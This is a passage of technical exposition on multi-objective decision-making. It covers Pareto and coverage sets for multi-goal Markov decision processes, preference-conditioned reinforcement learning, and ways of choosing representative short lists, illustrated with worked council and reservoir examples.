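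MOAR first tries the original pipeline with each available language model. It then repeatedly selects a pipeline to rewrite, and a language model chooses one of more than 30 kinds of rewrite and fills in the details. If the selected pipeline is in the more accurate half of those tried, the rewrite aims to cut its cost. Otherwise, the rewrite aims to raise its accuracy. MOAR runs the new pipeline on 40 sample documents, records its accuracy and cost, and adds it to the tree.

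To decide which pipeline P to rewrite next, Wei and colleagues define its contribution δ(P) as its accuracy minus the best accuracy of any other pipeline that costs no more. A positive contribution means that P extends the front. Starting at the top of the tree, MOAR moves at each branch to the pipeline with the highest value of

(average δ of P and its descendants) + √(2 ln N / n)

where n counts P and its descendants, and N is the same count for P's parent. The first term favours branches that have produced good pipelines, and the second favours branches that MOAR has rarely tried. A cap on the number of direct rewrites of each pipeline also keeps MOAR from spending its whole budget on one of them. Wei and colleagues chose this rule over hypervolume, a common measure of how much of the score space a set dominates, because they did not want to spend the budget on cheap but inaccurate pipelines.

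They gave MOAR 40 pipeline evaluations for each of six tasks and tested the results on 100 other documents per task. ABACUS, the strongest rival optimiser, could run four of the tasks:

| Task | Best accuracy, ABACUS | Best accuracy, MOAR | MOAR's cost to match ABACUS's best, as a multiple of ABACUS's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses in legal contracts | 0.694 | 0.762 | 0.290 |
| Video game reviews | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.003 |
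| Drug reactions in medical papers | 0.296 | 0.370 | 1.840 |
| Errors in clinical notes | 0.536 | 0.742 | 0.046 |

Wei and colleagues report that, on average, MOAR was 27% more accurate than ABACUS and matched its best accuracy at 55% of the cost. The relative cost varied widely by task, and on the drug-reaction task MOAR cost 84% more than ABACUS for the same accuracy. The average accuracy gain is closer to 23% if one uses the better of the two ABACUS versions tested on the drug-reaction task, as the table does.

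ABACUS returns the most accurate pipeline it can find within a cost limit. To get a Pareto front, Wei and colleagues ran it without a limit, then with limits of 50%, 25% and 10% of the cost of the pipeline it returned. This is the epsilon-constraint method with only three limits, so more runs might have improved ABACUS's front, especially at lower costs.

They also tested how much the search procedure contributes by giving a language model MOAR's new rewrites and letting it explore without that procedure. When collecting locations from declassified articles, the model found about a ninth as many as MOAR, but on clinical notes it was slightly more accurate than MOAR, at 0.755.

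Depending on the task, between 56% and 79% of the pipelines MOAR tried neither reached the final front nor led to one that did. Yet MOAR found 34% of the most accurate pipelines on the fronts only after the thirtieth evaluation, so a longer search would probably have found better ones.

The search cost $17 to $188 per task, about twice as much as ABACUS on average, but processing a large collection costs far more. For legal contracts, the search cost $44, while running the most accurate pipeline on a million documents would cost about $89,000. Another pipeline on the same front was 2.07% less accurate but 91.34% cheaper, which would save about $81,000.

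## Sets of policies for decisions over time

The council chooses and builds one transport plan, but a reservoir operator decides every season how much water to release, and each decision affects how much is left for the next. The operator's options are policies, which are rules that specify an action for each situation. With 20 situations and three possible actions in each, there are about 3.5 billion policies. Planners avoid listing them all by building the set of good policies one step at a time.

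### Reward vectors and value vectors

Researchers usually model decisions over time as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and the action taken. Each action ordinarily earns a single number as its reward, but in the multi-objective version it earns a vector of rewards, one for each goal.

The value vector of a policy π is the average total reward it earns on each goal:

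V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward vector at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It can be 1 if the process stops after a fixed number of steps. The value vector is the policy's score vector, so the earlier definitions of dominance and coverage sets still apply, with policies as the options.

### A two-step example

Suppose the operator makes one decision in spring and one in summer, and has two goals, power and water for farms. Releasing water in spring earns 5 points for power and leaves the reservoir low in summer. Holding the water back earns nothing at first, but then there is an even chance that rain fills the reservoir by summer. Otherwise it will be low. The summer options have these scores for power and farms:

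| Reservoir | Water for power | Water for farms | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | (16, 4) | (8, 12) | (8, 8) |
| Low | (4, 0) | (0, 8) | not possible |

The planner starts with the last decision. When the reservoir is full, using the water for farms dominates the even split, so the planner deletes the split. Each summer state now has a set of two vectors:

V(full) = {(16, 4), (8, 12)}

V(low) = {(4, 0), (0, 8)}

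If the operator releases water in spring, the planner adds (5, 0) to both vectors in V(low) and gets (9, 0) and (5, 8). If the operator holds the water back, the policy must say what to do in either summer state. There are four combinations, and each has the average of two vectors as its value:

| If full | If low | Value vector |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Power | (10, 2) |
| Power | Farms | (8, 6) |
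| Farms | Power | (6, 6) |
| Farms | Farms | (4, 10) |

The combination worth (8, 6) dominates the one worth (6, 6), even though no option dominated either of the summer choices that produce (6, 6). The planner therefore has to prune again after combining the sets. It deletes (6, 6), and also (9, 0), which (10, 2) dominates. The Pareto set in spring then has four policies, worth (10, 2), (8, 6), (5, 8) and (4, 10).

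The same three operations work for any number of steps. The planner adds the reward, combines the sets of the possible next states and prunes:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

V(s) = prune(all the vectors in Q(s, a), for every action a)

To add two sets, the planner adds every vector in one to every vector in the other. Early pruning is safe because the rewards add up, so if one way of continuing from a state dominates another, switching to it can't lower the policy's total on any goal.

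In *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search*, Painter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) show why each state needs a set of values rather than just an average. Search programs for large problems often estimate an action's value by averaging the results of trial runs. In their example, one action lets the agent go on to either (6, 0) or (0, 6), while two others lead to (0, 4) and (4, 0). If half the trials of the first action led to each result, its average would be (3, 3). An agent that cared only about the second goal would then choose the action worth (0, 4), even though the first action could have given it 6.

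### How the sets grow

In 1982, D. J. White extended set-valued planning to processes that never end. The planner repeats the three operations until the sets change very little. This is difficult because the sets can grow at every repetition.

One of White's examples, which Roijers and colleagues adapt in their survey, has a single state and three actions with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Sequences of the same length that use only the first two actions all have the same combined total over the two goals, so none dominates another. With a discount factor of 0.9, no two of them have the same value vector. There are more than a million such sequences after 20 steps.

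Mandow, Perez-de-la-Cruz and Pozas (2021), in *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision*, show that the number of solutions is exponential or infinite in the vast majority of interesting cases. They keep the number manageable by running White's method with limited precision. In the three-action example, rounding every score to the nearest 0.1 would leave fewer than 300 undominated vectors after 20 steps.

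According to *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025), another problem with White's equations is that some solutions require policies that depend on more than the current state and time. This doesn't happen with a single goal. Suppose the reservoir reaches the same level in August after a wet or a dry spring. When the planner combines the sets, it may pair "use the water for power" after a wet spring with "use it for farms" after a dry one. A deterministic policy can do this only if its choice in August also depends on the spring weather.

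### Planning for weighted sums

The sets are often much smaller if the agent will use a weighted sum. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) introduced convex-hull value iteration, which keeps a vector at a state only if it is best there for some choice of weights. In the reservoir example, this removes (5, 8), because the line from (8, 6) to (4, 10) passes above it at (5, 9). In the three-action example, the only policies left are always taking the first action and always taking the second.

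The method is correct because, for any fixed weights, taking the best vector from each set turns the recurrence into the standard planning recurrence for a single reward.

Barrett and Narayanan illustrate this with guinea pigs in a maze that has four stashes of food. The stashes' scores for hay and carrot are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). No guinea pig with a weighted-sum utility should go to the fourth stash. The third is best when the weight on hay is between 0.4 and 0.6, so an experimenter who sees a guinea pig head for it can infer that the animal's weight on hay lies in that range.

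They also tested the method on a grid where an agent collects two resources and risks attack on two enemy squares. For any non-negative weights, one of six policies was best. In the worst case, however, every deterministic policy is best for some weights, so the method cannot rule any out.

A planner could instead run single-goal software once for each choice of weights, but there are infinitely many choices. Roijers and colleagues remark that guaranteeing a complete coverage set from a finite number of runs would take a nontrivial result. Optimistic linear support, which Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek developed for problems with several cooperating agents, gives such a guarantee. It uses the results of earlier runs to choose which weights to try next.

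The council's five plans show how this works. Let w be the weight on speed. The planner first solves the problem for w = 1 and gets A, then for w = 0 and gets D. A and D both have a weighted sum of 6 at w = 0.5. The best achievable utility is the highest of several straight lines at each w, so between two known values it can't rise above the line that joins them. It is 10 at both w = 0 and w = 1, so it is at most 10 at w = 0.5, where a new plan could improve on A and D by up to 4 points.

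The planner solves the problem at w = 0.5 and finds B, with a utility of 7. B ties with D at w = 0.4 and with A at w = 2/3. By the same reasoning, a new plan could gain at most 0.8 at w = 0.4 and 0.67 at w = 2/3. The method is "optimistic" because it tries the weight with the largest possible gain first. It finds nothing better at either weight and stops after five runs, having proved that A, B and D are enough. A council that could accept a loss of up to 0.8 points could have stopped after three runs.

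The guarantee holds because, as Bachtler proves in general, solving the problem at the extreme points of the regions where each option is best finds every option needed. With more goals, these regions have more extreme points, and the number of runs can rise steeply. *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) uses a similar search when the single-goal software is only approximate. If each run gets within a factor α of the best weighted sum, the resulting set is within a factor (1 + ε)α of the best for all weights, where the user chooses ε. The search can also skip some of the extreme points.

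### Which policies the set must contain

Some agents need more than deterministic policies that always take the same action in the same state. Roijers and colleagues classify the possibilities by whether the weights are known before planning, whether utility is a weighted sum, and whether the agent may choose at random. In their terms, a stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a non-stationary one may also depend on the time.

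| Utility function | Random choice allowed? | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes or no | One deterministic stationary policy | Coverage set for weighted sums, made of deterministic stationary policies |
| Any increasing function | No | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary | Pareto set without duplicates, including non-stationary policies |
| Any increasing function | Yes | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies | Coverage set for weighted sums, made of deterministic stationary policies |

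If the agent values its rewards by a weighted sum with known weights, it can combine them into one number at every step. By a standard theorem, an endless single-reward process with discounting always has a best policy that is deterministic and stationary, so choosing actions at random doesn't help. If the weights are unknown, the theorem applies to each choice of weights, so a set of such policies is enough.

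When utility is not a weighted sum and the agent must act deterministically, a policy that changes its action over time can dominate a stationary one. In White's three-action example with a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action has a value of (10, 10), and neither of the other two stationary policies dominates it. Alternating between the first two actions does, with a value of about (15.8, 14.2). The alternating policy dominates whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

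An agent with known weights may therefore need a non-stationary policy, and an agent with unknown weights may need a Pareto set of them. This is the hardest case in the table. In 2007, Wiering and de Jong simplified it by considering only policies that take the same action whenever they return to a state, but that rules out the alternating policy.

If random choice is allowed, the agent can toss a fair coin at the start to decide which of the two actions to take forever. This gives an average value of (15, 15). An agent that knows its weights can use one such mixture. If it doesn't know them yet, it can store just the deterministic policies in the coverage set for weighted sums and mix neighbouring ones once it knows its utility function.

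As with the council's lotteries, these mixtures are sure to help only an agent that cares about average scores.

### Why non-linear utility breaks step-by-step planning

Reward vectors add up from one step to the next, but utilities may not, as the earlier example of an agent judged by its lower total showed. Roijers and colleagues give a similar example with the Chebyshev function. Suppose the reference point is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5, and the small constant ε is 0.01. An agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), without discounting. The total is (3, 3), which matches the reference point, so

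utility of the total = 0

If a planner applies the function to each step separately, the shortfall on one goal is 3 each time:

utility of one step = −(0.5 × 3) − 0.01 × (0.5 × 3) = −1.515

sum over two steps = −3.03

The mistake can change the agent's choice. A policy that earns (1, 1) twice has a total of (2, 2) and a utility of −0.51, so it is worse than the first policy. But adding up its utilities step by step gives −2.04, which makes it look better than the first policy, whose sum is −3.03.

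The agent may also need to remember what it has already earned. In another example from the survey, utility is the smaller of the two reward totals, and the agent can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5) to its earlier rewards. If it already has (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), for a utility of 7. If it has (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), for a utility of 5. The current state is the same in both cases, so a policy based only on that state can't make the right choice in both. Treating the running totals as part of the state solves the problem but creates many more states, which slows learning.

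### Utility of the average and average utility

When results are uncertain, the planner must also decide whether to average before or after applying the utility function. Write G for the total reward vector of a single run, which depends on chance. The two criteria are:

utility of the average outcome = u(E[G])

average utility of the outcomes = E[u(G)]

The literature calls them scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. Suppose the reservoir operator judges each year by the smaller of its two scores:

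| Policy | Wet spring | Dry spring | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold; power if full, farms if low | (16, 4) | (0, 8) | 6 | 2 |
| Hold; farms if full, power if low | (8, 12) | (4, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| Release, then farms | (5, 8) | (5, 8) | 5 | 5 |

An operator who can make up for a bad year in a good one should judge policies by their average results and hold the water back. If the operator needs both power and farm water every year, they should release some water in spring, because both policies of holding it back result in either no power or no farm water after a dry spring.

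The planner deleted the second policy, worth (6, 6), early because the first dominates it. But for the operator who needs both every year, the second policy is twice as good as the first.

Röpke and colleagues use a filter that compares whole distributions, and it would keep this policy. With two goals, the filter discards policy Y in favour of policy X only if, for every pair of thresholds, X is no more likely than Y to score at or below both. X must also have a strictly better distribution on at least one goal taken alone. The resulting set always contains the usual Pareto set and can be larger.

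They prove that the filter is safe for agents for whom a higher score on one goal never makes extra points on the other more valuable. The patient in their own example, who multiplies effectiveness by comfort, is not in this class. Suppose one treatment has an even chance of scoring (1, 1) or (0, 0), and another has an even chance of (1.01, 0) or (0, 1). The filter discards the first, although it gives this patient an average utility of 0.5 and the second gives 0.

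### One network for many policies

So far the planner has known the probabilities and rewards. In reinforcement learning, the agent must learn them by trial and error, and experience is usually scarcer than computing time. Training a separate policy from scratch for each choice of weights wastes much of it. Roijers and colleagues describe two ways to reuse experience. A new policy can start from the one the agent learned for the most similar weights, or the agent can use data it gathered under one policy to improve others.

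A preference-conditioned policy extends the second idea. One neural network takes the current state and the weights on the goals, and outputs a probability for each action. A second network, the critic, takes the state, an action and the weights, and estimates the total reward the agent will receive for each goal. During training, a program picks many different weights, and the networks learn from stored past experience. Afterwards, the user can enter any weights and get a policy for them without more training.

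The network thus stands in for a whole coverage set, but without a guarantee like that of optimistic linear support. It can perform well for some weights and badly for others, so researchers test it with many weights. They often report its hypervolume, which measures how much of the score space the resulting policies dominate, and its expected utility, the average utility over the weights tested.

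Weighted sums are awkward for such a network because a small change in the weights can abruptly change the best policy. If the council may mix plans, then A, B and every mixture of them are equally good when speed has a weight of 2/3. Only A is best at a slightly higher weight, and only B at a slightly lower one.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid the jump with a smooth version of the Chebyshev function:

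u(v) = −τ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(pᵢ − vᵢ)/τ)

The smaller τ is, the closer this function comes to the usual Chebyshev function. They prove that, when all weights are positive and the agent may choose at random, each choice of weights leads to exactly one Pareto-optimal value vector, and every such vector comes from some choice of weights. Small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the vector, provided no weight gets too close to zero.

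The training method reduces the non-linear problem to a series of weighted sums. In each round, it calculates how much a small gain on each goal would raise utility, and uses those amounts as temporary weights. The goal with the largest weighted shortfall tends to count most. The method then improves the policy for this weighted sum, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. After k rounds, the remaining loss of utility is at most proportional to 1/k.

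The proofs cover problems small enough to store in a table, so the case for neural networks rests on experiments. Kubo and colleagues tested six methods on eight tasks with discrete actions from MO-Gymnasium, a standard collection of multi-goal environments. Each method had two million steps of experience per task and eight random seeds. They ranked the methods from best (1) to worst (6) on each task and averaged the ranks:

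| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Even spacing of the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 | 4.75 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 | 4.75 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 | 2.38 |
| Smooth Chebyshev without the full update | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.62 |
| Smooth Chebyshev with the full update | 1.75 | 3.12 | 3.25 |

The full method is clearly ahead on hypervolume. Its lead in expected utility is small compared with the uncertainty of about half a rank, and C-MORL's policies were more evenly spaced. The tests on eight robot-control tasks with continuous actions used only the simpler version, because the full update is hard to keep stable there. Among methods that do not learn a model of the environment, the simpler version tied with COLA on hypervolume and came slightly behind it on expected utility. Among methods that do learn a model, it came first on both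 measures.

The method optimises the utility of average scores, so a user who will run the policy only once may still need something else.

### Losing coverage by relabelling experience

A popular way to make better use of experience in reinforcement learning is to relabel failures as successes. If a robot arm was supposed to reach one point but reached another, the program stores the attempt as if the second point had been the target. The example is valid because the arm did reach that point.

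Some researchers have also applied hindsight relabelling to preference weights. If an agent was asked to balance two goals equally but earned mostly the first, the program records that it had been asked to favour the first. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is often harmful. When a simulated hopping robot falls over after a few steps, its movements don't demonstrate how to achieve any particular balance of speed and energy, but relabelling still trains the critic to treat them as what the user wanted.

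One study tested four algorithms on nine MO-Gymnasium control tasks with two or three goals, for 36 combinations. CAPQL and GPI-PD were existing algorithms, and the other two were variants with one component replaced. Every run had 150,000 steps, and most comparisons used 16 random seeds. Relabelling reduced expected utility in 19 combinations, improved it in one and made no clear difference in 16. The largest loss was about four standard deviations.

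A simple error caused part of the damage from earlier versions. Standard relabelling replaces negative scores with zero before turning them into weights. Energy costs are always negative, so the new weights ignored them. Correcting this removed the harm on one task with a simulated four-legged robot, but the 19 losses remained.

In the combinations that relabelling harmed, Bonin and colleagues found that utility fell below 90% of its level without relabelling for an average of 69% of possible weights. The critics had mostly learned the trade-offs the agent happened to achieve and neglected the others. Noisy training data doesn't seem to be the cause, because the critics' errors were smaller on relabelled examples in 34 of the 36 combinations.

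With CAPQL on the two-goal hopping task, relabelling half of the examples did no harm, relabelling three-quarters cost about half a standard deviation, and relabelling all of them cost 3.5. The critic apparently needs to keep only some examples with their original weights. The remedy is to blend the two sets of weights:

weights used = 0.75 × weights requested + 0.25 × weights achieved

If the user asked for (0.5, 0.5) and the agent achieved (0.9, 0.1), the program records a blend of the two, (0.6, 0.4). Blending restored 16 of the 19 combinations that relabelling had harmed to their original level and cut the share of neglected weights from 69% to 6%. It also more than doubled the gain in the one combination that relabelling had helped, but worsened one that relabelling had not affected. The tests do not cover discrete actions or more than three goals, so the blend may not work as well there.

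### Routing experience to several policies

An agent can also store a few separate policies and choose among them when it learns the weights on its objectives. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, train such an ensemble. They repeatedly estimate how well each policy would do on each recorded run, given that run's weights, assign the run to the policy with the highest score, and update each policy using only the runs assigned to it. This prevents experience from one trade-off from disturbing a policy that serves another.

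Mixing policies from the ensemble can't do better than choosing the best one for each set of weights when utility is a weighted sum of the scores, but it sometimes can when utility is a non-linear function of the average scores.

Zhang and colleagues also define a conflict coefficient, which measures how much the policies differ in the states they visit and the actions they take there. The coefficient is 0 when the policies behave alike. In a test with two targets, routing gave no benefit when the targets coincided, and its benefit grew as they moved apart. An agent whose goals require similar behaviour therefore has little reason to train several policies.

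On Meta-World, a benchmark with ten robot-arm tasks, the ensemble succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the best rival, a network that shares modules between tasks. On three simulated robots that pursue several goals, it achieved the highest hypervolume:

| Method | HalfCheetah (millions) | Hopper (tens of millions) | Ant (tens of millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGMORL | 0.11 | 1.23 | 0.17 |
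| CAPQL | 3.29 | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| Q-Pensieve | 4.85 | 1.61 | 1.83 |
| GPI-LS | 5.00 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| Ensemble with random assignment | 3.17 | 1.56 | 1.81 |
| Routed ensemble | 5.17 | 1.83 | 2.03 |

The comparison with random assignment isolates the effect of routing, since both ensembles have the same number of policies. Routing raised hypervolume by 63% on HalfCheetah but only 17% on Hopper and 12% on Ant. The lead over Q-Pensieve on Hopper and Ant is smaller than the variation in Q-Pensieve's results, so it is less certain.

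The user must also choose how many policies to train. Among ensembles of two to five policies, three worked best on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and five on Ant. The theory behind the method assumes that mixtures of a few basic policies can reproduce the best behaviour for every choice of weights. On Hopper, the average error of this approximation was 0.443 with three basic policies and still 0.231 with fifteen, so a small ensemble there is at best an approximate coverage set.

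## Cutting the set to a short list and choosing from it

The council can argue about four plans one by one, but not about the 220 or so that represent a billion ways of setting 30 road junctions. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, note that the trade-offs can be overwhelming even with three or four goals. Yet most people who commission such a search want one answer. A car maker, for example, may want a single engine design to produce.

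A computer can help by choosing a subset S of k options to represent the whole Pareto set P. The person making the decision sees only S. There are about 22 quadrillion ways to pick 10 options out of 200, so the computer needs a measure of how good a subset is. Researchers use several measures, which often rank subsets differently.

### Measures of a short list

Two of the measures describe how well the person will do when choosing from S. Let u be any utility function the person might turn out to have:

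expected utility of S = average over u of [ max u(v(s)) over s in S ]

worst-case regret of S = max over u of [ max u(v(x)) over x in P − max u(v(s)) over s in S ]

Expected utility is the average value to the person of choosing from the short list S when their future priorities are unknown. Calculating it requires a probability for each possible utility function. Regret is the most the person could lose by choosing from S instead of the full set, and calculating it requires only a list of the possible utility functions.

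Other measures use the scores alone. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two options, which is the sum of the differences between their scores on each goal. Then

spacing of S = min d(s, t) over all pairs s, t in S

coverage distance of S = max over x in P of [ min d(x, s) over s in S ]

If the spacing is large, no two options on the list are near-copies. If the coverage distance is small, every omitted option resembles one on the list. Hypervolume, the measure researchers often use to compare whole fronts, also works for short lists:

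hypervolume of S = volume of all points z with r ≤ z ≤ v(s) for some s in S

Here r is a reference point the analyst picks. With two goals, each option covers a rectangle with opposite corners at r and at the option's scores, and the hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once.

Suppose the council wants a short list of two plans. It will use a weighted sum, the weight w on speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the reference point is (0, 0). Higher is better for expected utility, hypervolume and spacing, and lower is better for the other two measures:

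| Pair | Expected utility | Worst-case regret | Hypervolume | Spacing | Coverage distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7.33 | 4 | 52 | 6 | 10 |
| A, C | 7.50 | 2 | 44 | 12 | 6 |
| A, D | 8.00 | 1 | 36 | 16 | 6 |
| B, C | 7.33 | 2 | 56 | 6 | 6 |
| B, D | 7.80 | 2 | 56 | 10 | 6 |
| C, D | 6.50 | 6 | 36 | 4 | 12 |

A and D are the best pair for expected utility, regret and spacing, but they tie for last on hypervolume, which favours plans that do well on both goals. B alone covers an area of 48, more than A and D together. A council that sees only A and D loses at most one point by missing B, at w = 0.5. Four of the six pairs tie on coverage distance.

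The choice of reference point can reverse the hypervolume ranking. A and D cover no area when measured from (2, 2), the lowest score on each goal, but cover 836 when measured from (−20, −20), more than any other pair.

Expected utility and regret depend instead on the assumed family of utility functions. If the council judges plans by the smaller of speed and half the clean-air score, A and D have a utility of only 2, while B and C have 4. A and D are therefore a good short list if the council is sure it will use a weighted sum, but a risky one if it might want a compromise.

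Adding B to the best pair raises expected utility only from 8.00 to 8.13, which is the value of the full set, so a longer list would not help. B is the best single plan but is not in the best pair, so a greedy program, which adds one plan at a time, would start with B, add D and reach only 7.80. Greedy methods are popular because they are fast, and Zhang, Li and colleagues note in *Gliding over the Pareto Front with Uniform Designs* that they typically guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable value.

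The same paper proves, for straight-line distance, that if the front is one unbroken curve or surface, the k points with the best spacing have a coverage distance at most four times the smallest possible. This is useful because spacing is easier to optimise than coverage. With two goals, the best-spaced points include both ends of the front and have equal gaps between them, so at least one place on the list is wasted for someone who would never accept the fastest plan with the dirtiest air.

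### Choosing a short list like a committee

Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, treat choosing a short list as electing a committee of k members, with the options as candidates and the goals as voters. The committee should represent the candidates who were not elected, rather than satisfy the voters as in an ordinary election. The voters' scores are used only to show which candidates are similar.

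Voting theorists compare election rules by writing down axioms, or requirements that a good rule should meet, and checking which rules meet them. Boehmer and Wittmann do this for spacing, which they call uniformity, and for coverage distance. They also propose a new measure, directed coverage, which is based on the lead of one option over another:

lead of x over s = Σᵢ max(vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(s), 0)

directed coverage of S = max over x in P of [ min lead of x over s, over s in S ]

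The lead of x over s counts only the goals on which x is ahead, because a person who is shown s instead of x loses nothing on the others. If one option scores (1, 0), another scores (0, 0.01), and there is room for only one, coverage distance is the same whichever the computer picks, while directed coverage selects (1, 0). For the council, the pairs B with C and B with D have the best directed coverage, at 2 each. The pair A with D has 4, because B leads A by 4 points and D by 6.

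| Requirement | Spacing | Coverage distance | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a listed option never removes it from the list | No | No | Yes |
| Splitting an option into two near-copies does not disturb the list | Yes | No | No |
| A listed option that is extreme on some goal stays listed if it becomes more extreme | Yes | No | No |
| The list always includes a standout | No | No | Yes |
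| The list always includes an outlier | No | Yes | No |

Choosing the pair with the smallest coverage distance can violate the first requirement, as the council's own plans show. Suppose engineers raise plan B's clean-air score from 6 to 6.5. B and D were previously tied for the smallest coverage distance, but the change moves B further from A and leaves A and C as the only best pair, with a coverage distance of 5.5. Improving B has therefore removed it from the short list. Directed coverage avoids this because an improvement can only increase B's lead over other plans and reduce their lead over B.

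The improved plan B is also a standout, meaning its smallest lead over any other plan is larger than any other plan's lead over it. It leads every other plan by at least 4 points, and none leads it by more than 3.5. Choosing plans by spacing would omit it too, because A and D are still the furthest apart.

An outlier is an option that is further from every other option than any two of the others are from each other. Replacing any option on the list with the outlier never reduces the spacing, so at least one best-spaced list includes it. Spacing fails the last requirement only because a list without the outlier can tie with one that includes it. Directed coverage can omit an outlier that differs from the rest mainly by being worse.

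Boehmer and Wittmann consider the first two requirements broadly desirable and say whether the other three are desirable depends on what the list is for. The third requirement applies even when an option becomes more extreme by getting worse. If plan D's speed fell from 2 to 0, a measure that met this requirement would still have to list D. This makes sense for a list meant to show variety, but much less for one meant to lead to a good choice.

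If the person will use a weighted sum, regret is never higher than directed coverage. No weight exceeds 1, so the utility lost by choosing s instead of x can't exceed x's lead over s. Regret may be much lower than directed coverage. For A and D, regret is 1 and directed coverage is 4.

All three measures, though, add up points on different goals as if they were worth the same, so none is neutral between the goals. If the planners scored speed out of 30 instead of 10, directed coverage would select A with B or A with C. Analysts who want to avoid asking about preferences still have to choose the units, and that choice determines how much of one goal counts as equal to a given amount of another.

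### Finding the best list

With two goals, a computer can quickly find the best list for each of the three measures, because it can place the options along a line without changing the distances between them. Subtracting each option's clean air score from its speed score puts A at 8, B at 2, C at −4 and D at −8, so A and B are still 6 apart. The computer then works along the line and builds the best list from the best lists for shorter stretches.

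This no longer works with three goals, where Boehmer and Wittmann prove that the problem is NP-hard for each measure. The problem is easy for any fixed number of goals if each goal only approves or rejects an option. For example, five such goals allow at most 32 different score vectors, so a computer can try every list. If each goal ranks the options without scoring them, nobody yet knows whether the problem is hard for a fixed number of goals above two.

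NP-hardness does not rule out exact answers for sets of moderate size. Boehmer and Wittmann found the best lists for 19 fronts with two or three goals, after cutting any front with more than 200 options down to a random 200. Each list contained 5%, 10% or 25% of the options. Six of the fronts came from simulated agents trained on a task with two goals. The table gives average results for those six, with lists of 10%, as percentages of the best result that any of the three methods achieved:

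| List chosen for | Spacing (higher is better) | Coverage distance (lower is better) | Directed coverage (lower is better) | Hypervolume (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | 100.0 | 132.0 | 234.6 | 97.9 |
| Coverage distance | 60.8 | 100.0 | 182.3 | 98.7 |
| Directed coverage | 38.5 | 347.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The pattern was similar on the other fronts. Lists chosen for spacing or coverage distance were at least 50% worse on directed coverage than lists chosen for that measure. Hypervolume differed much less, by at most 8.5 percentage points. Lists chosen for directed coverage usually scored best on hypervolume, which suggests that their options are slightly better overall. But nobody chose an option from these lists, so the experiments can't show which list would lead a person to a better decision.

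### Looking at the options

Many analysts still start by plotting the whole set. In a parallel-coordinates plot, each goal has its own vertical axis, and each option is a line that crosses every axis at its score. Osika and colleagues show one for a reservoir problem with four goals, where the many lines are already hard to tell apart. Analysts can instead draw a scatter plot for each pair of goals, but five goals need 10 plots and ten goals need 45, and it is hard to follow one group of options from plot to plot. Highlighting the best option for each goal makes the picture clearer, but these extremes may not be what anyone wants.

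Software can also look for patterns in the set. A decision tree, for instance, can produce simple rules that separate the options a person likes from the ones they don't. Clustering groups similar options together, so the person can look at one from each group.

Most such methods group options by their scores. Neuvonen, Wildemeersch and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Supporting strategy selection in multiobjective decision problems under uncertainty and hidden requirements*, group them by what each option would do. They address hidden requirements, which people notice only when they see a concrete plan. In one of their examples, a hypothetical country wants to limit both deaths and economic damage in an epidemic. Two schedules of lockdowns and tests might have nearly the same results, yet the government might be able to carry out only one. A list chosen by scores would probably include just one of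 the two schedules.

Their procedure first removes options whose results change too much when the assumptions behind the model change slightly. It then clusters the remaining options and shows one from each cluster, with charts of its schedule, results and risks. Without the first step, a cluster's representative might be too fragile to use. If the charts reveal a new requirement, the analysts go back and revise the model or the search. Each round of revision takes time, and the method suits urgent decisions partly because it needs few of them.

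### Narrowing the set with questions

A person can also narrow the set by answering questions about real options, which can be easier to judge than abstract weights.

In Lust's *Interactive Pareto local search with imprecise trade-offs*, the user first sets a maximum number of options. Whenever the search finds more than that, the program prompts the user to compare two of them. It picks a pair with similar scores on all but two goals, so the user has only one trade-off to consider. Each answer rules out some weights, and the program drops the options that are inferior under the remaining weights.

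With the council's plans, the program might ask whether the council prefers B or D. B is 6 points faster, and D is 4 points cleaner. Suppose the council says B. If it uses a weighted sum, then

8w + 6(1 − w) ≥ 2w + 10(1 − w), so w ≥ 0.4

The weight on speed must now lie between 0.4 and 1. A weighted sum changes in a straight line as w changes, so a plan that is at least as good as another at both ends of this range is at least as good everywhere in between. The program can therefore treat the two ends as new goals and run the ordinary dominance filter on them:

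| Plan | Weighted sum at w = 0.4 | Weighted sum at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 10 |
| B | 6.8 | 8 |
| C | 6.4 | 4 |
| D | 6.8 | 2 |

B dominates C and D, so the council's one answer has cut four plans to two. If the council had answered D instead, w would be at most 0.4 and only D would remain.

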